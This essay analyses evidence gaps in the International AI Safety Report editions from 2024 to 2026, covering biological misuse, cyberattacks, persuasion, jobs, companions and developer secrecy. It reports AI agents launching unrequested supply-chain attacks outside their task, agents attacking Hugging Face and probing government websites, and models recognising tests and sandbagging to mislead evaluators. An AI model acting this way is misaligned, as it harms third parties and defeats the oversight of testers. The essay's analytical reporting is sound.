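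Automation could make manual skill matter less. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that leading models match or exceed experts on tasks that combine biology and software, and that OpenAI's o4-mini wrote and ran instructions that a laboratory robot used to assemble DNA. Hong's participants did all their work by hand, so their results are weak evidence of what someone with such a robot could do. No public laboratory trial appears to have used the models of 2026. The 2025 trial took eight weeks and its results came out six months later, so by the time a new trial was published, the models it tested would probably also have been surpassed.

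### Cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are common, but records of them rarely show what AI contributed. One security company reported that ransomware attacks on industrial organisations had risen by 87% in a year. This might be because attackers were using AI, defenders had become better at noticing attacks, or ransomware had become more profitable. Bengio and colleagues judge that AI's contribution to the rise was limited and probably secondary, but they have not measured it.

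Most of the direct evidence of misuse comes from AI developers and security companies. A developer can see misuse only on its own service. In November 2025, one developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work in an intrusion. If the attacker had run an open-weight model on a private computer, no developer would have had a record to report. Published cases therefore depend on which models criminals choose and how hard companies look for misuse. A company that bans more accounts may have more misuse or better detection.

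Tests of what models can do are easier to run, but they don't fill this gap. The 2026 edition describes an AI system that placed in the top 3% of a hacking competition for high-school students and then solved none of the problems in a professional one. Most tests also measure skills separately, whereas a real attacker has to find a target, get in, avoid detection and recover from mistakes. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems could not yet do all of this reliably without human help.

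Newer results from the UK AI Security Institute suggest that this is changing. According to The Next Web, the institute reported in September 2026 that an early version of GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber filters switched off, launched unrequested supply-chain attacks on targets outside its assigned task in 29.2% of simulated runs. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%. A supply-chain attack compromises a component that other people's systems rely on. The result is worrying for anyone who plans to give such a model wide access to computers, but it can't be converted into a number of real attacks because it comes from a simulation without the product's filters.

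To measure AI's effect on crime, investigators would need to record in a consistent way whether they found evidence of AI use in each attack they examine. They would still miss cases where attackers used AI only for planning. And because both attackers and defenders are adopting AI, total damage could stay level even if AI made each side much more effective.

### Persuasion

Bengio and colleagues found good evidence from experiments that AI can change people's opinions, but very little evidence from outside them. In one study with almost 77,000 participants, talking to a model about a policy issue shifted opinions by 12 percentage points on average. Outside experiments, only about 1% of the content that social media companies flagged as misleading was AI-generated, and AI companies that investigated influence campaigns on their services found little sign that people had shared the material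 widely.

If one person in 100 in the target audience talks to the AI, a 12-point effect on those people moves average opinion by 0.12 points. Getting people's attention often costs more than producing the content, and AI does less to reduce that cost. But hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every day, so a company or government that influenced a popular chatbot would not have to pay to reach its users.

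Most comparisons in the 2026 edition were between AI and people with no special skill at persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) have since tested AI against champion debaters, professional canvassers and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. Across four experiments and 18,978 conversations, AI was reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their topics, did research beforehand and could win £1,000.

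The study is also relevant to two other gaps. One is how AI persuades people. AI's advantage seemed to come from producing more information more quickly, and coached experts could match AI when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. The other is whether AI affects what people do as well as what they say they believe. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

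These results are strong evidence that AI's persuasive power extends beyond opinion surveys, but they don't show how often anyone uses it to manipulate people. Many people already approve of giving to a children's charity, so persuading them to donate doesn't establish that AI could get them to act against their own values. The canvassers also had to work in text, without the face-to-face contact their job normally involves.

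Another open question in the 2026 edition is whether AI is equally good at spreading true and false beliefs. Testing this in realistic conditions raises an ethical problem, because researchers would have to deceive people about things that matter to them. They can correct the false belief afterwards, but then they can't study how long it would have lasted.

### Jobs

Economists usually want to know whether AI has changed employment among workers who use it or whose employers use it. Data on AI use by occupation are scarce, particularly outside the United States. Most studies therefore use "exposure", a measure of how many of a job's tasks AI could technically perform or help with. By one estimate, about 60% of jobs in advanced economies are highly exposed.

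Exposure to AI can be a poor proxy for its use. A translator at an agency that bans AI is highly exposed but doesn't use it. Suppose AI reduces employment by 10% at firms that adopt it, and 30% of firms in exposed occupations have adopted it, compared with 10% elsewhere. Employment would then fall only about 2 percentage points more in exposed occupations than elsewhere. A study could easily miss this difference, even though the effect at firms that use AI is five times as large.

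Figures on AI use also vary widely between sources and may not distinguish between kinds of use. In one American dataset, reported use ranged from 1.4% in construction and agriculture to 18% in the information sector, while another source found that 46% of American workers were using general-purpose AI by mid-2025. A worker who asks a chatbot to improve one email and a firm that has automated its customer service may both count as users, but they should have very different effects on employment.

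Bengio and colleagues cite national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no clear relationship between AI and overall employment. Other studies they cite found that, in American jobs exposed to AI, employment fell among young workers but held steady or rose among older ones. In August 2026, a Stanford update by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers.

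The findings are compatible, and the Stanford update's own title begins "No Widespread Displacement". Young people in the most exposed jobs are such a small group that an effect on them is hard to see in a national total. If they made up 2% of all workers, an invented figure, a 19% shortfall would lower total employment by less than 0.4%, and the drop would be smaller still because some of those affected would have found work elsewhere.

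The evidence that the shortfall exists is stronger than the evidence that AI caused it. Software jobs, for example, are highly exposed to AI, but software companies might have cut junior hiring because borrowing became more expensive. Comparing firms that adopted AI with similar firms that didn't would help. One British study comes close. It found that firms with high exposure slowed their hiring after ChatGPT came out, especially for junior positions, but it too measured exposure rather than adoption.

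Even less is known about the jobs that AI creates. On one freelance market, demand for work such as writing and translation fell sharply after ChatGPT's release, while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%. Researchers know which existing jobs to watch for losses, but a new occupation may not appear in official statistics until years after people start working in it.

### Companions and lost skills

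AI's effect on people's autonomy is even harder to measure, because researchers don't agree on how to define autonomy in this context. They have mostly studied narrower questions, such as whether people lose skills they hand over to AI and whether AI companions (chatbots designed for emotional relationships) make their users lonelier.

One clinical study found that, three months after their clinic introduced AI, doctors were about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it. A study lasting a few months can't show whether the skill keeps declining, levels off or returns with practice. If the decline levels off, a few days a month without AI might be enough to maintain the skill, but if it continues, a hospital could eventually have nobody able to notice the AI's mistakes.

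Some studies find that heavy users of AI companions are lonelier and see other people less, while others find that chatbots reduce loneliness. Lonely people may be more likely to use a companion, so a survey at one point in time can't show whether the loneliness or the use came first. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people for years and record how much they use the product. Bengio and colleagues found few studies of this kind, and an early one found no measurable effect on emotional dependence or social health.

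Long studies are also difficult because the product changes during the study. Someone who began using an AI companion in 2024 may have talked to several different models since, each with its own personality and memory. The study would measure the effect of that sequence, which no later user will experience.

Companies have much better data. OpenAI has estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and that 0.07% show signs of psychosis or mania. With 700 million weekly users, that is about 1 million people in the first group and 490,000 in the second. But these figures don't show whether ChatGPT caused or worsened anyone's condition, since some people would show these signs without a chatbot. Outside researchers can't investigate further without conversation records, which companies have good privacy reasons to withhold. Users could instead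 donate their records to a study, though those who volunteer may differ from those who don't.

### What developers keep to themselves

Outsiders lack more than access to conversations. Developers usually publish little about their training data, vary widely in what they reveal about their safeguards, and use models in-house that are more capable than those available to the public.

Companies have real reasons for secrecy. A competitor could copy an expensive mixture of training data, and a detailed account of a filter could help people evade it. Developers also withhold some results of biological tests because the results could be dangerous. Without some protection for trade secrets, companies would have less reason to pay for research, including safety research.

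Without access, outsiders cannot check a developer's claims. In many sciences, a sceptic can repeat the experiment, but almost nobody can afford to repeat the training of a leading model, and the cost of training one has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Secrecy can also hide bad practices, such as training on unlicensed work. Because training data strongly affect what a model can do, an auditor who can't see them may not know which dangerous abilities to test for.

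Trade secrecy is a better reason to withhold some information than other information. The recipe for a training dataset is commercially valuable, though a company could show it to a regulator in confidence. A competitor would seem to gain much less from learning how many serious incidents a company had last year or how many accounts it closed for fraud, and these are among the figures researchers need most. A company may still fear that publishing honest numbers would make it look worse than a competitor that publishes nothing, which is a reason to require all companies to publish them at the same time.

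Existing disclosure rules for businesses don't solve the problem. *Whose Risks Count?* compared 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies described in US securities filings. It had to leave out privately held developers because they don't file. Even for the companies it covered, a match meant only that the filing mentioned the relevant type of risk, so the filing might contain nothing about the incident itself.

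### New duties and promises

Some governments now require developers to report incidents. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* quotes a draft of the accompanying code of practice, which asked companies for the chain of events and an analysis of the root cause. These details would be far more useful than a news story for preventing similar incidents. California's SB 53 also sets incident reporting requirements. When Bengio and colleagues finished writing, both sets of rules were too new for anyone to assess their effect.

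Reporting duties depend on a company noticing an incident and recognising that it is serious. After agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face announced the attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. The public can also learn of incidents late. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites, and the Associated Press dated those incidents to the summer.

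Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce its power under the AI Act to demand documents and information from developers of general-purpose models, and it can fine companies that refuse or give misleading answers. This could fill some gaps that years of voluntary transparency have left, such as how a company tested a particular safeguard. But the Commission has to know what to ask for, and independent researchers may learn nothing new because the answers go to the Commission.

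An auditor with regular access could find problems that nobody thought to ask about. Outside checks on whether companies follow their own safety frameworks have been limited, partly because no standard audit exists. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would too, according to the news agency ANI.

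Embedded evaluators could examine models before release, including those that a company uses only internally, which outsiders know least about. Their findings will be more valuable if the company can't choose evaluators it expects to be lenient or dismiss those who criticise it. They also need to be free to publish without the company's approval, except for details that would be dangerous or reveal a trade secret. Otherwise, everyone else will still have to rely on what the company chooses to release.

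## How the gaps changed from 2024 to 2026

Embedded evaluators are a recent proposal for an older problem. In the interim report of May 2024, the first in the series, Bengio and his co-authors already described the capabilities of general-purpose AI as hard to estimate reliably. Many gaps in the February 2026 edition similarly date back to earlier editions. Researchers have narrowed some of the earlier gaps, others reappear in slightly different words, and a few are gone only because the report no longer covers the subject.

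### How each text marks a gap

The interim report's executive summary distinguishes areas of scientific consensus from areas with "different views or open research questions". An open research question is narrower than an evidence gap because it excludes facts that a company knows but hasn't published.

Contributors restructured the text for the January 2025 edition, published by the UK government, to highlight evidence gaps and key challenges for policymakers. The 2026 edition mentions both features again in a passage on changes since 2025, just after a reference to "new structural elements", so someone who starts there could easily think that both were new that year.

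The two Key Updates mention unknowns in the running text rather than under a heading for gaps, and the second gathers some of them in its conclusion. A gap that appears under a heading in February 2026 but not in October 2025 therefore didn't necessarily arise between those dates.

### Seven subjects compared

The table shows what each text treats as unknown. The May 2024 column relies mainly on the executive summary. The January 2025 column uses the Chair's note on OpenAI's o3 model, which Bengio wrote after the rest of that edition. A dash in that column means the note doesn't mention the subject. The two Key Updates share a column because the first covers capabilities and risks and the second covers safeguards and risk management.

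| Subject | Interim report, May 2024 | Chair's note, January 2025 | Key Updates, late 2025 | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | What systems can do | What o3 can do outside tests | How accurate and useful tests are | Whether tests predict usefulness or risk |
| Interpretability | Why a model gives a particular output | – | Whether written reasoning matches a model's actual reasoning | How a particular input leads to an output |
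| Robustness | How to prove that a system is safe | – | How well safeguards work in real use | The same, and how well open-weight models resist tampering |
| Risk management | How well society's precautions will work | Whether o3 brings major new risks | What level of risk is acceptable | Whether new reporting laws work |
| Biological misuse | How likely AI-enabled attacks are | What o3's scientific skill means for attacks | Whether AI would help realistic attackers much | How test results translate into risk, and whether experts or novices gain more |
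| Loss of control | How likely it is | What o3's results mean for it | Whether behaviour seen in laboratories also occurs in real use | Whether tests miss dangerous abilities |
| Labour | How likely large effects are | What o3's results mean for jobs | Whether young workers in exposed jobs are losing out | How large future effects will be |

The gap in interpretability has changed least. In May 2024, Bengio and colleagues called techniques for explaining a model's outputs "severely limited". Almost two years later, researchers still often couldn't trace how an input leads to an output. Reasoning models gave them something new to examine, the chain of thought, but the first Key Update called it an open question whether people could rely on it for oversight.

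The gap on biological misuse has changed more. In October 2025, there was "significant debate" over whether current systems would substantially help realistic attackers. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues were asking whether AI mainly helps experts or novices, which largely assumes that it helps someone. Recent studies and benchmarks had suggested that AI could provide much more assistance than the internet alone, but Bengio and colleagues wanted larger studies to confirm this. They also listed two gaps that the October text doesn't mention. Researchers have tested AI's contribution to chemical weapons less than to biological ones, and most evaluations test one tool at a time, although an attacker could combine several.

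According to the second Key Update, one reason the robustness gap persists is that models and attacks change so quickly that it is hard to test safeguards under realistic conditions or collect systematic data on them. New results also showed that safety could fail in unexpected places. In one study, researchers trained models to write insecure code, and the models then gave malicious advice on unrelated topics. A company that adapted a model for programming and checked only its code could miss this.

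### The evidence dilemma becomes the purpose

In his Chair's note of January 2025, Bengio described the evidence dilemma without naming it. He wrote, in the edition published by the UK government, that policymakers would often have to weigh benefits and risks without "a large body of scientific evidence". He presented this as a challenge the report had identified, so he was summarising the edition. The name probably comes from the same edition, because Bommasani and his co-authors already started from the evidence dilemma in their *Science* article that July.

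Neither Key Update uses the term, but the first describes three companies that had to act without knowing whether their models were dangerous and chose to add safeguards.

By February 2026, the evidence dilemma had become part of the report's stated aim. The 2025 edition had the general aim of providing scientific information for policymakers. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that they aim to help policymakers navigate the dilemma, and they also use it to justify their choice of subjects. This aim gives them more reason to show what is missing, so the report's gaps could become more prominent even if scientists knew no less than before.

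### Tests that models recognise

Some gaps are new because researchers found something they hadn't known to worry about. Evaluation awareness is the clearest example. The first Key Update listed it among the developments since the previous edition was finalised in late 2024. A small number of studies had found models that identified a test and produced outputs that could mislead the testers, for example by deliberately underperforming.

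They were cautious about what this meant, because most of the evidence came from laboratories and other research had found that models weren't yet good enough at such behaviour to cause harm in real-world use. They saw "significant uncertainty" about how often the behaviour would happen outside experiments.

Four months later, the 2026 edition reported that it had "become more common" for models to distinguish tests from real use, and warned that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Its executive summary doesn't repeat the caveat about laboratory evidence. Evidence collection ended before December 2025, so the firmer wording rests on only a few months of additional research.

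This gap exists because AI has progressed. The question of how a model behaves when it recognizes a test applies only to models that can tell a test from ordinary work. More research and more capable models can therefore lengthen the list of unknowns, and a longer list doesn't mean that the science is getting worse.

### The subjects dropped in 2026

Other gaps have disappeared because the report's scope changed. According to a footnote in the 2026 edition, the previous edition also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. In that earlier edition, as published by the UK government, the contents page shows these four subjects taking up 29 of the 96 pages in the chapter on risks. Another nine pages of that chapter were on the global divide in AI research and on market concentration, which also no longer have their own sections.

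The 2024 interim report listed biased decisions and privacy violations among its first examples of harm, and one of its headings was a question about whether fairness in general-purpose AI was achievable. The contents page of the 2026 edition lists nothing comparable, although nobody had closed these gaps.

Parts of the dropped subjects survive elsewhere in the work of Bengio and colleagues, usually as a different kind of problem:

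- Bias is now partly a limit on performance. The section on current capabilities mentions that a model asked for restaurants may fail to suggest any in poorer areas.
- Energy appears as a possible obstacle to further progress in AI. In 2025 the question was what AI's energy use does to the environment.
- The global divide appears in figures on use. More than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

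These changes affect which evidence appears to be missing. The 2026 edition discusses whether power stations can keep up with data centres, which is the open question if energy is seen as an obstacle. A reader might not realise that it was also still unclear how much pollution data centres cause, which is what matters if energy is seen as an environmental risk.

The edition also adds a section on risks to human autonomy, including dependence on AI companions. The previous edition's contents page lists no such section. The addition is hard to explain by a focus on frontier AI capabilities, because a lonely person can become attached to a fairly ordinary chatbot.

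In his foreword, Bengio gives two reasons for the narrower scope. Uncertainty about emerging risks is high, so he thinks a rigorous analysis of them is especially valuable. He also wants the report to complement other work, including that of the UN's scientific panel.

One objection to the first reason is that a literature review can only summarise existing studies, and there are fewer of them where uncertainty is greatest. Policymakers might gain more from a review of a subject with hundreds of scattered and conflicting studies. Bengio could answer that experts can still explain what is plausible when there is little evidence, and that policymakers are less likely to find this elsewhere.

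The original mandate could support either edition's scope. According to Bengio and colleagues, the Bletchley Declaration emphasised risks at the frontier but also recognised AI's effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy.

The second reason depends on whether other bodies cover the rest. The UN panel published its first report in July, after the 2026 edition came out in February. The Indian Express article *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act* lists the report's seven themes, which include environmental impacts, human rights and democracy. Copyright doesn't obviously fit under any of the seven.

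The UN panel has also covered unequal performance across languages. Phillips (2026), in *The United Nations' First Scientific Report On AI*, highlights the panel's finding on Tigrinya, a language with 7 to 9 million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation, which most people would consider a routine technology, has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "antibiotics" into "insecticides". Such an error could kill a patient. The case supports Bengio's division of labour, since another panel did cover the subject, but it also shows what a focus on frontier AI leaves out.

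### Old gaps under new headings

The 2026 edition makes some familiar problems, such as data contamination, easier to find. In October 2025, Bengio and colleagues discussed contamination in the middle of their chapter on capabilities. They reported that up to 35% of the text in models' answers matched problems in the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified word for word, compared with 18% for similar tasks from other benchmarks. This suggests that the models had memorised part of the test.

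In February 2026, contamination appeared under "Evidence gaps", where Bengio and colleagues called the integrity of benchmarks a "growing concern". The passage gives no figures for how bad contamination is. The older passage already covered the problem and has better evidence of its size, so comparing only the headings would wrongly suggest that the problem emerged over the winter.

A gap can also seem to vanish because of the heading it appears under. In October, Bengio and colleagues found it unclear whether AI would help cyberattackers or defenders more. The question is just as open in the 2026 edition, but it appears among the section's findings and in the executive summary. The passage on evidence gaps in cybersecurity covers other questions, such as how to measure AI's hacking ability and its contribution to real attacks.

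A small change of wording in a summary can also hide an unknown. The first Key Update describes a competition run by DARPA, a research agency of the US defence department, in which one AI system found 77% of the "synthetic" flaws in 54 million lines of code and repaired 61%. The organisers had planted these flaws. In the executive summary of the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that an AI agent in a competition identified 77% of the vulnerabilities "present in real software".

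This is presumably the same result. The new wording isn't strictly false if the organisers planted the flaws in real programs, but most readers will take it to mean flaws that programmers made by accident. Those may be harder to find, since nobody has a list of them to check against. The new wording therefore hides an evidence gap that is visible in the first description, namely how well the system would do on accidental flaws.

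### What tests are worth

All five texts describe a gap in evaluation. The problem was basic in May 2024, when the interim report said that the capabilities of AI systems were difficult to "estimate reliably and define precisely".

By January 2025, AI models had impressive test results, but it wasn't clear what those results meant for real-world ability. OpenAI's early results for o3 included a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that Bengio had thought was out of reach. In his note for the UK government's edition, he pointed out that there was no public information about o3's real-world abilities, particularly on open-ended tasks. OpenAI hadn't released the model, so outsiders couldn't test these abilities themselves.

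The first Key Update gave figures for the difference between models' performance on tests and at work. It reported that the best models solved over 60% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, but results were much lower when researchers tried to imitate ordinary jobs.

| Task | Best result |
|---|---|
| Customer service in a simulated company | Under 40% |
| 175 tasks at a simulated small software firm | 30% |
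| Open-ended web tasks, such as planning a trip | 12% |

These figures narrowed the gap, because they gave employers a rough idea of how far a high score might overstate a system's usefulness. They also came with possible explanations. Some models' scores fell by as much as 65% when researchers rephrased the questions, which suggests they relied partly on familiar wording. On a programming test designed to limit contamination, the best reasoning model solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones. Another possible explanation is that an office worker can learn how a company operates, which the systems of the time couldn't.

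The figures don't measure real use, though. Two of the three come from simulations, although experts judged the customer service scenarios realistic 90% of the time. The comparison also mixes different kinds of work, so part of the difference may be that planning a trip online is harder for a model than fixing a bug.

The tests themselves may contain errors. The first chart in the Key Update shows progress on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of more than 2,500 expert-level questions, on which the best score had reached about 26%. The Key Update also cites an article by the research organisation FutureHouse, whose title claims that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers are probably wrong, but the Key Update says only that evaluations have "known shortcomings". If so many answers are wrong, a chemist who answered every chemistry question correctly would still be marked wrong on many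 of them, and a score of 26% is hard to interpret without checking which questions the model got right.

In November, the second Key Update applied the same doubt to safety measures and concluded that there were few shared metrics for how well safeguards perform in the real world. Studies had found that companies' evaluation reports were often hard to interpret because they left out details. Even leading companies often had no system for connecting incidents with their safety documents, so a company could pass its own tests and never link them to a later incident they should have predicted.

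The 2026 edition calls the problem the "evaluation gap", a term neither Key Update uses. Bengio and colleagues call the gap "emerging", although they wrote in October that such gaps "persist". In the introduction to the first chapter, they write that tests often overstate a system's "practical utility", but in the executive summary they write that test results fail to predict "real-world utility or risk".

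The second description is broader and more worrying, because it includes dangerous abilities that a test has missed.

So the original gap is now two gaps, one about usefulness and one about risk. Researchers have narrowed the first, although their figures go out of date within months. The second now involves a harder question. In 2024, a tester who doubted a result could hope to resolve the doubt with a more careful test. By 2026, the tester also had to ask whether the model would behave the same way when it detected no signs of testing, which another test of the same kind can't answer.

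### Updates between editions

The Key Updates were meant to keep the report current between editions, which Bengio had improvised with his Chair's note on o3. According to the foreword to the first Key Update, AI can change significantly within months or even weeks. For example, Bengio and colleagues wrote in Transformer that the length of software tasks the best systems could complete half the time grew from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025. It had roughly tripled, so the January edition was out of date on this point by the end of the summer.

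A second reason for regular updates is that they leave a record of what seemed remarkable at the time. People quickly get used to new abilities, which makes it hard to keep an accurate sense of how fast AI is improving.

Faster publication helps most with gaps that researchers can study quickly. A new model's benchmark scores are available within days, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that people need time to fit AI into their work and researchers need time to collect data on the effects. The first Key Update could therefore report large gains in mathematics and programming, but little about jobs beyond the finding that overall effects remained limited. More frequent reports may even make the evidence dilemma look worse, since each one adds a lot of evidence about capabilities and very little about harm.

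The Key Updates also list fewer writers (18 and 13, compared with 33 for the 2026 edition) and no companies or civil society organisations as reviewers. That seems a reasonable trade-off for speed, but it gives outsiders less opportunity to point out gaps the updates omit.

No new text seems to have followed the 2026 edition, but the series hasn't necessarily slowed down. The first Key Update came out eight and a half months after the 2025 edition, and the same interval after the 2026 edition would end in the second half of October.

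Until then, the newest official assessment that Bengio helped to lead is the UN panel's, and it presents the evidence dilemma differently. According to The Indian Express, the panel warns that policymakers who wait for complete certainty may respond only after serious harm has occurred. The newspaper doesn't mention the opposite danger, that early rules could be ineffective or harmful. If the panel's full report, expected in 2027, also leaves that danger out, governments will hear a much stronger case for acting early from the UN than from the International AI Safety Report, even though Bengio helped to lead both.

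## Who cites the report, and for what

By October 2025 the International AI Safety Report, which the UK government had commissioned, described itself as "already shaping debates" among researchers and policymakers. Citations are one way to check that claim. Because the report identifies gaps to guide research, the most telling citation would come from someone who began or funded a study because the report said the evidence was missing. Citations more often support a fact about AI or use the evidence dilemma to explain why a decision is hard.

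### What a citation count would miss

Scholarly indexes count how many publications cite a text, which works badly for a series of five texts with similar titles. The 2025 *Science* article by Bommasani and his co-authors cites the interim report's title with the year 2025. The citation is almost certainly to the first full edition, because the article describes a report by 96 experts, and that edition, published by the UK government, lists Bengio and 95 other authors. An index that matches titles could credit the citation to the wrong text. The website of ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, also dates the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* to 2025, although it came out in May 2024.

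An index might also count the UN scientific panel's document twice, because its references list the 2026 edition once with the address of the report's website and once with that of an online archive.

Age also distorts comparisons between editions. By October 2026 the first full edition had been available for 20 months and the second for eight. If researchers cited both at the same monthly rate, the older one would have two and a half times as many citations. Indexes of scholarly work also often leave out government web pages, although the report was written for governments.

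Even an accurate count would give all citations equal weight, so finding the ones that matter requires reading the documents. For example, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites the report, along with another work, for the statement that techniques for studying AI systems' safety are "central to studying AI risks". Hardly anyone would dispute this, and the passage would be just as convincing without the citation.

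### Borrowed facts

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites the 2026 edition at least six times in its preliminary report, mostly for facts. One is that AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad earlier than many experts had predicted. Another is that developers cannot withdraw an open model after releasing it.

This saves the panel from tracing each claim to its origin, but readers who want to check a claim have to go through two documents. It also passes on the report's mistakes. For example, the 2026 edition's executive summary describes planted software flaws as "present in real software", and a government that relied on the summary would unknowingly repeat the mistake.

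The *Science* article explains why a source like this is attractive. Health policy experts can rate the quality of evidence with formal systems such as GRADE, while comparable procedures for AI are only beginning to develop. The article says the report's authors instead judge sources by their originality, their impact, and how open they are about methods, earlier work, limitations and opposing views. Anyone who cites the report as an authority is therefore trusting that judgement.

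People can cite a gap in the evidence as a finding about the industry. Bengio and colleagues described company secrecy as an evidence gap, and the UN panel cites their edition for the conclusion that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". That seems a fair use, since withholding information is also something companies do.

The Australian government's use is more debatable, because its web page on the 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues treats uncertainty about the pace of AI progress as a reason for precautions and doesn't mention research that might reduce it. The government first cites "increasing evidence that AI systems are creating real-world harms". It then says that progress up to 2030 could slow, continue or accelerate, and that this "highlights a further need" for developers, researchers and policymakers to manage risks. The page also notes that the report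 makes no specific policy recommendations. Preparing for several outcomes is still sensible, and the edition itself calls such planning essential.

Australia is not independent of the report either, because it nominated Liming Zhu, of the national research agency CSIRO, to the report's Expert Advisory Panel, whose members are supposed to promote the findings at home.

### How the evidence dilemma changes as it travels

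The *Science* article credits the evidence dilemma to the report and includes both the danger of acting early and the danger of waiting. It uses the dilemma to introduce its case for policies that produce evidence faster.

The UN panel also uses the term and cites the 2026 edition for it, but describes a different problem. According to its executive summary, the evidence policymakers need may arrive only after the moment to decide has passed. A later chapter comes closer to the original, saying that policymakers must either decide now with "insufficient scientific grounding" or wait and perhaps miss their chance. Neither passage describes what could go wrong if they decide now, which is half of the original dilemma.

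The UN's publicity does not present the problem as a dilemma. The web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* calls it a "crucial evidence challenge". The press release (United Nations, 2026) quotes Secretary-General António Guterres as saying that "the cost of waiting is rising" and urging leaders to act without delay.

That may be good advice, but it isn't a dilemma, because the only danger in it is from waiting. In the earlier calculation comparing acting with waiting, this would mean counting the damage that occurs before the evidence arrives and ignoring the chance that the early measure fails. A minister who learned the term from the UN would have little reason to ask whether a proposed law could be reversed.

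Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, so an outsider's misreading can't explain this change. The panel may have thought its readers, many of them in countries with few AI rules, were more likely to act too late than too early. Or it may just have shortened the idea.

The panel describes several ways to measure AI better, including tests in changing environments and monitoring after release, and calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable".

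### The UN panel and its own list of gaps

The UN General Assembly created the panel in 2025 to assess AI regularly, document where scientists agree and disagree, and identify urgent gaps in knowledge. Its work should be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. The panel's 40 members include two Americans and two Chinese, and all serve in a personal capacity.

The panel's report went to governments at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Mila, Bengio's research institute, says the co-chairs describe it as a common baseline for all governments, including those of countries that don't develop AI. The panel also plans short briefs on pressing issues, such as AI and child safety, and an annual report in time for the second Dialogue in New York in May 2027.

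The preliminary report lists seven examples of areas in which the panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions:

- whether productivity gains on individual tasks will add up to gains for whole economies
- how AI will affect the labour market
- how far AI helps non-state groups misuse biology and chemistry
- AI's use of energy, water and minerals, and the pollution and waste it causes
- the effects of the global supply chain, from mining to the disposal of hardware
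- how well governance measures work
- how effects on individuals add up to effects on society

The 2026 edition has similar gaps on jobs, biological misuse, human autonomy and the effects of new laws. The clearest difference is the environment, which Bengio and colleagues dropped as a risk in 2026, partly to complement the UN's work. The panel did take it up, and found no standard way to measure and report AI's environmental effects across the whole life of a system.

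Testing, interpretability and safeguards don't appear among the seven, but that doesn't mean the panel considers them settled. An earlier chapter discusses models that memorise answers, recognise tests or deceive their users.

The two bodies differ on which questions about AI and biology are still open. The UN panel writes that studies show AI "progressively lowering the expertise threshold" for developing and using bioengineered agents, and it treats the size of the resulting risk as the unknown. In February, Bengio and colleagues still described a debate over whether AI mainly helps novices or experts. The large laboratory trial published between the two reports found no clear benefit for novices, though it couldn't rule one out. The panel's firmer wording therefore needs support, but the panel cites none in its paragraph on the gap.

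The General Assembly also limited the panel to non-military matters, which excludes autonomous weapons and any biological or chemical misuse that concerns the military. The panel therefore can't investigate one of the gaps, how states use AI in weapons work, even though its members come from several of the states that would hold the data, much of which is classified.

Only one of the seven items, the one on the environment, has a reference, and it isn't to the 2026 edition. The panel may still have taken some of the gaps it lists from that edition, but its members could equally have known about them from their own work.

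### Turning gaps into a research agenda

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a research programme based on the report. It came out of a meeting in Singapore in April 2025, which brought together more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It "builds on" the report, drawing research proposals from it and from 13 other named sources, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute.

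Song and colleagues also used the report as a template. They took its definition of general-purpose AI, and they say the report inspired their division of the field into assessing risks, developing safer systems and controlling systems after deployment. A note in their chapter on risk assessment links the chapter to section 3.3 of the report. Removing these borrowings would change the document's structure, which is not true of most citations.

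The 2026 Singapore Consensus followed a second meeting, on 18 and 19 May, with participants from 13 countries. It calls itself an "agenda-focused complement" to the report. This is useful because the report doesn't rank the research gaps it identifies.

The agenda groups its priorities under seven policy areas, several of which correspond to gaps in the 2026 edition. Under child safety, it calls for research on how often AI-generated sexual abuse occurs and how it affects children. Under mental health, it proposes real-world trials in which developers release a system cautiously and in stages, as doctors do with a new treatment. These trials would provide the evidence on companion chatbots that short surveys can't. The agenda doesn't rank the seven areas, so it wouldn't help a funder with enough money for only one decide which to choose.

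The agenda also leaves out research on AI policy, because it covers only technical work. For example, it omits the question of whether a government's new incident-reporting law is working, which is among the gaps in the International AI Safety Report and in the UN panel's list.

Readers of the report may be most surprised by the doubts the agenda raises about research as a remedy. It says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. It calls the science on child abuse imagery "comparatively mature" and lists the main obstacles as standardisation, adoption and safeguards that users can remove. A better estimate of how many children are affected would help a government decide how much to spend on the problem, but developers could start filtering their training data without one.

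### The same people on both sides

Many of the people behind these documents also worked on the International AI Safety Report. The interim report lists 44 authors, and the table shows how many of them reappear in these documents.

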